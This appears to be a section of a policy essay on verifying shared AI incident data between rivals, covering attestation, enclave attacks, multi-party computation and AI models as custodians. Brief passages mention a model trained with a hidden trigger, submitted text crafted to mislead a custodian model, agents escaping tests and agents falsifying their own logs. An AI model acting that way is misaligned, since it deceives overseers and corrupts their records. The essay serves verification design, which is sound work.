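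The companies would still have to agree on who controls the machine. Whoever designs the chip, manufactures it or owns the building where it runs might be able to add a hidden switch or a side channel. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) notes that no established standard exists for who should run such a machine, and suggests a neutral operator that all participants trust. Rival companies in one country might find such an operator, but the United States and China would have more difficulty. British officials similarly doubted that there was an acceptable source of "privileged inspectors" for warheads.

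### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed to keep data and code hidden from the computer's owner. Large cloud companies already rent out computers that have one. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe its main properties. The processor prevents all other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing the protected program, and it encrypts the program's memory. It can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. For a custodian, this would work as follows:

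1. The members agree on a program, examine its code and calculate its hash.
2. The operator loads the program into the protected part of the chip, and the chip calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
3. A member sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key stored in its hardware.
5. The member checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that the hash and the random number are correct.
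6. The member sends its incident data to the program over an encrypted connection.

In symbols, the chip produces

σ = Sign(k, h, r)

where k is the secret key, h is the hash of the program and r is the member's random number. Without r, an operator could replace the program with a doctored one and send members an old attestation.

The same signature helps with certification and authentication. Contributors can use it to check that the program they approved will handle their data. If the program also signs its answers, recipients can check where an answer came from. An inspector who sees a green light on a warhead detector has no comparable evidence about the software that produced it.

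But the attestation only identifies the program. If the members overlooked a flaw in the code, the chip will correctly attest to a flawed program. The members also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He assume that everybody does and will accept any attestation signed with the manufacturer's key. A manufacturer that secretly kept copies of its chips' keys could sign false attestations on an ordinary computer. Two American companies might accept that risk with an American chip, but a Chinese ministry probably would not.

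Duddu and He also leave side channels out of their analysis. Shumailov and colleagues explain that someone who times a calculation, or measures the power it uses or the radio waves it gives off, may be able to work out a secret key.

### Physical attacks on protected chips

In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a computer could defeat these protections cheaply. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays a report that an attack called TEE.fail worked against the latest products of the three leading makers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker needs a few minutes with the machine and control of its operating system. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended an earlier attack that worked only with an older type of memory.

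The makers did not promise to fix the problem. AMD said it had no plans to mitigate the attack because it does not claim to protect against physical attacks, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). Intel also said its protections still do not cover such attacks. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that all three makers exclude physical attacks and that none states this prominently. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, which would probably be expensive. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory.

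Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly fears network intruders and trusts the cloud company to secure its building. It is a serious gap for a custodian shared by rivals, because some of them may fear the building's owner. An operator left alone with the machine for one night could tamper with it, just as a host with the last private access to a warhead detector could. The custodian would therefore still need seals, cameras and an unbroken chain of custody, even with attestation.

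Attacks through software are also common. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, calls the record of hardware security "mixed at best". It cites an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments and related features. A high count may partly reflect how hard people looked. But the paper also mentions a graduate student who broke a highly certified Intel security chip with a laptop, and an expert who said that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained.

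### Which nuclear remedies carry over

Joint design carries over well to software. British and Norwegian engineers had to build two barriers so that each country could study one, but copying a program is free. Every member can examine its own copy at home, for as long as it likes and with any tools, because that copy has never held a secret. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, programmers can also write code that keeps only what it needs, whereas a human inspector remembers what he sees.

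The difficulty is the amount of code the members have to trust. A program that compares two lists can be short, but it runs on an operating system. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues suggest a specialised system with far fewer functions, and note that some hypervisors, which separate the tasks running on one computer, have only tens of thousands of lines. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that code of that size does what its specification says. It would still be far larger than the 4,000-byte program on Princeton's Apple IIe.

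The members could also design the chip together, but commercial makers treat their designs as trade secrets. A party that does not trust the designer has to check that the finished chip matches the design and that the design contains no hidden switch. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip could include a well-known open security module as a decoy, without connecting it to the parts that matter.

Random selection should work better for chips than for neutron counters, because factories make chips in large numbers. Suppose the members buy 1,000 processors and take 50 apart. If somebody had altered one chip in ten, the members would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of missing every altered chip (0.9⁵⁰). If somebody had altered only one chip, the chance that the custodian used it would be one in 1,000. A simple processor costs a few dollars, but Baker and colleagues give a price of $30,000 for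 an Nvidia H100, an AI chip, so destroying 50 of those would cost $1.5 million.

These odds assume that an examination always finds an alteration, which is doubtful for modern chips. Laboratories can remove a chip's layers one by one and scan each with an electron microscope, but a chip may have up to 100 layers and details a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scanning only the security module, though they class this as ambitious. Kowitt and colleagues, who built the analogue warhead barrier, think current techniques cannot rule out undeclared circuits. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits, so ordinary optical inspection would not have revealed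 the change. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that removing layers from selected parts of a chip might expose such changes.

Each chip also needs its own secret key, and taking the chip apart would not reveal whether the manufacturer had kept a copy. The members would have to watch the chips generate their keys, or install the keys together. They would also have to stop the manufacturer from replacing the approved software through its normal right to issue updates.

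A custodian that only compares numbers or lists could realistically run on simple hardware. A log of 17,000 identifiers, at 32 bytes each, would take up about half a megabyte. A basic processor could compare two such lists, and members could wait an hour for the answer. Chipmakers normally sacrifice some security for speed, but a chip for this custodian wouldn't need to be fast. The custodian would also need only a few chips, so its members could pay for a design that would be too slow or expensive for a data centre. However, even a simple modern chip would be much harder to examine than a 6502, and a custodian that ran an AI model would need some of the most complex chips made.

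A host would refuse to have a warhead detector inspected after use, but a machine custodian can be inspected in part. Recipients can examine a clean copy of the program after it has given an answer, and the attestation is evidence that the same program produced that answer. Contributors will not let a rival's laboratory have the chip, however, because it has handled the secrets. Shumailov and colleagues say that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have no built-in way to guarantee that nothing remains after a calculation, so operators have to switch them off and on again.

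Another advantage of a digital calculation is that the same simple program run on the same data should always give the same answer, whereas radiation measurements vary randomly. Two rivals could therefore run the agreed program on two machines in the contributor's building, one supplied by each side, and release the answer only if the results matched. Somebody would have to tamper with both machines to falsify the answer. But either machine could leak the data, so the contributor would have to control everything that left the room.

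### Calculating without a shared machine

Secure multi-party computation removes the need for a shared machine. Several parties calculate an agreed result from their private data, and each learns only the result. Each party uses its own computer, so nobody has to certify or authenticate a rival's chip.

A sum is the simplest case. Suppose companies A, B and C have had 4, 7 and 2 severe incidents and want to know the total without revealing their own numbers. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum. Each company splits its number into three shares, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to its number. Company A, for example, picks 37 and 81 and adds 86, because the three sum to 204, which ends in 04. Each company then keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

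| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 37 | 81 | 86 | 04 |
| B's number | 52 | 19 | 36 | 07 |
| C's number | 90 | 45 | 67 | 02 |
| Total announced | 79 | 45 | 89 | 13 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and announces the last two digits of the sum. The three announcements, 79, 45 and 89, add up to 213, and the last two digits give the total, 13. B has seen only the 81 from A, so A's number could still be anything from 0 to 99. The neutron counter proposed by Glaser and colleagues, which starts from a secret value, uses the same arithmetic.

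The total itself can still reveal something. B and C can subtract their 7 and 2 from 13 and learn that A had 4 incidents, and no method of calculation can prevent this. This simple version also assumes that everybody follows the rules. If B announced 44 instead of 45, the total would be 12 and nobody would notice. Stronger versions detect such cheating but require more work.

Private set intersection applies the same idea to lists. Two companies learn which identifiers appear on both lists and nothing about the rest. This is the matching design for incident logs without a custodian. It doesn't stop a member from entering guessed identifiers.

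Digital zero-knowledge proofs are useful when only one party has data. A company could publish the hash of its incident log and later prove, without showing the log, that the log with that hash contains no incident above the agreed threshold. Some of these proofs need no exchange of messages with a checker, so the company could publish a single proof that every rival and government could check.

Both methods use whatever data the owner enters. If company A enters 0 instead of 4, the calculation correctly gives 9. A company that leaves an intrusion out of its log can produce a valid proof that the log contains no intrusion. Cryptography can keep data secret, as the Princeton method does, but it doesn't physically measure the object.

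### An AI model as the custodian

Cryptographic methods need precise questions and structured data, while incident reports are often free text. Two companies might describe the same attack in different words, with no identifier in common. Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, propose using an AI model as the trusted third party. The participants agree on the model, the question, the form of the input and the permitted answers. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data unsafely. The model reads the business's code and may answer only "yes" or "no".

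The paper sketches a hardware version that closely resembles an information barrier. The parties X-ray a chip that contains one fixed model and compare the image with the blueprints. The chip sits in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, has memory that erases itself, and can answer only with a number from 1 to 10. The paper acknowledges that this approach lacks the mathematical guarantees of cryptography, because the privacy and correctness of the answers depend on assumptions about how the model behaves.

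Duddu and He say they have built the first working system of this type, with a language model inside a trusted execution environment. One intended use is to let two banks with secret lists of suspicious accounts learn which kinds of fraud appear on both. AI companies could ask a similar question about how their agents escaped from tests. The model may still repeat a secret in its answer, which the chip's protection does not prevent. Duddu and He therefore trained the model to resist requests for the sensitive text and added a monitor that rewords answers that give it away indirectly.

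They report negligible leakage and a drop of less than six percentage points in the model's performance on other tasks. They also tested it against attackers who knew how the defence worked. But the data's owner decides in advance what is sensitive. In their worked example, the secrets are names in a passage about Old English, such as "Mercia". An AI company could easily mark its passwords, but marking every sentence from which a rival might infer what an unreleased model can do would be much harder. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" protects the company better, but the recipients lose the detail that made a language model useful.

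A model is also much harder to authenticate than a threshold test. An engineer can read a line of code that compares a number with 500, but nobody can read a modern language model's billions of numerical settings and tell how it will answer for every report. An attestation shows which model ran but not whether its answers were fair. The model's developer could have trained it to answer "no" whenever a certain phrase appeared, and this hidden switch would leave no suspicious circuit or line of code to find. Many of the custodian's members would be companies that make such models, and each would have good reason to reject a rival's.

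Contributors could also try to manipulate the model through the text they submit. Full attestation requires an open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Shumailov and colleagues point out that this would let an adversary test inputs privately until some wording produced the desired answer. Warhead attributes with known thresholds have a similar weakness. With incident logs, the manipulation might come from an AI agent rather than the company, since an agent that falsifies its own log could write text that misleads the model.

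Models also make unintended errors. Shumailov and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check 1,000 puzzles in which no two linked points may have the same colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time. Of the solutions it accepted, 83 per cent were valid, but it recognised only 14 per cent of all the valid ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are a poor guide to current performance. Gemini wrote a correct program for checking the puzzles more often than it checked them correctly itself. This suggests that the members of a custodian could get better results by having a model turn their question into a short program, which they would then read and run.

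For now, cryptography cannot replace the protected chip when the custodian is a large model. According to Duddu and He, running a language model under encryption reportedly takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). At 200 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take about 11 hours.

### What proposals for AI agreements take from arms control

Most research on verifying AI agreements addresses the larger task of checking whether a state or company follows rules on how it trains and uses AI. Baker (2023) made an early comparison with nuclear treaties in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, working mostly as a contractor for OpenAI at the time. He examined treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Russian arms limits and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, though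 weaker predecessors had missed secret facilities in countries such as Iraq and Libya. He concluded with "qualified optimism" that states could verify rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. They would first need to develop secure ways to inspect the chips without exposing users' data, and to start with a limited system that they could strengthen later.

Baker's evidence that secrecy is manageable comes mainly from inspections in which nobody measured a warhead. New START inspectors counted covered reentry vehicles, for example, and IAEA inspectors check civilian nuclear material. His successful cases are therefore little evidence of whether rivals can trust a machine that has read a secret. He acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers "no obvious analogues" to verification based on software or hardware. The American, Russian and British–Norwegian barrier projects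 are closer analogues than that suggests, because their engineers had to authenticate electronics and code. But Baker is right about treaty practice, since no treaty has used their machines.

Other writers doubt the comparison because AI leaves little to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that there is no similar way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but would find no physical trace in a data centre that distinguishes a permitted calculation from a prohibited one.

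Baker and colleagues (2025) partly answer this objection by proposing power meters on AI chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, and trusted computers that repeat parts of a declared calculation to see whether the results match. These checks might reveal a large undeclared training run, but they would be much less useful for incidents, because an agent that breaks into a website may use no more power than one that books a flight.

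Another of their proposals would help more with false or missing records. AI chips would sign a certificate for each task they ran and keep a protected count of the certificates. If a company had 5,000 certificates and its chips had counted 5,001, an inspector would know that one was missing. A limited version already exists. A signed record of an agent's activity would be harder to falsify than an ordinary log, although somebody would still have to recognise the activity as an incident. The record would also depend on the security features of AI chips, which Baker and colleagues expect to remain vulnerable unless there is a major effort to secure them, possibly including replacing millions of chips.

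Some authors are more hopeful about what is already possible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. In its view, rules on data centres could be verified within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many ideal methods are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. Field Test 34 supports this, though the extra access also exposed more secrets.

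A proposal published by Uppsala University (2026) draws on the organisations that monitor the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, rather than on warhead inspection. A global network would watch electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and an anomaly could trigger an inspection without one state accusing another. The network would not rely on the owner to report everything, but like the power meters, it is suited to large computing projects.

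The design closest to an information barrier is Baker and colleagues' "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that can examine a company's models, data and code. The inspecting party supplies, guards and runs the computers. The inspected party controls the surrounding room and can block radio signals, search people as they leave and limit how much data goes out. This resembles a warhead inspection in which the inspector supplies the detector and the host controls what leaves. Each party directly controls what it cares about most, but the inspecting party has to leave its computers in a room that the other party controls.

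*If you can't trust, then verify* is more pessimistic about shared chips, saying that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust. It describes a draft by Naci Cankaya in which each side uses only its own chips. Glass splitters copy every message that enters or leaves a data centre, and one copy goes to a computer belonging to the inspecting party. That computer may send out only hashes, which the data centre's owner checks first. The inspecting party then picks some outputs at random, and a second computer of its own, in a sealed room on the site, repeats the calculations that produced them. This second computer has full access to the data, but only a signed verdict leaves the room.

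If n random checks find no violation, the inspecting party can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3/n of the outputs break the rules. With 300 checks the limit is 1 per cent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This assumes that each check would detect a violation and that all traffic passes through the splitters.

Two rivals could adapt the sealed room for incident data, with each side's computer reading the other's log and sending out only "match" or "no match". The log's owner could read that message, but the attached digital signature would look like random digits. If the signing method allowed several valid signatures for the same message, the computer could leak part of the log through its choice of signature. The two sides could prevent this by picking a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, which the owner can check with the public key. They would also have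 to fix when the verdict leaves the room, because a computer could leak information by answering early or late.
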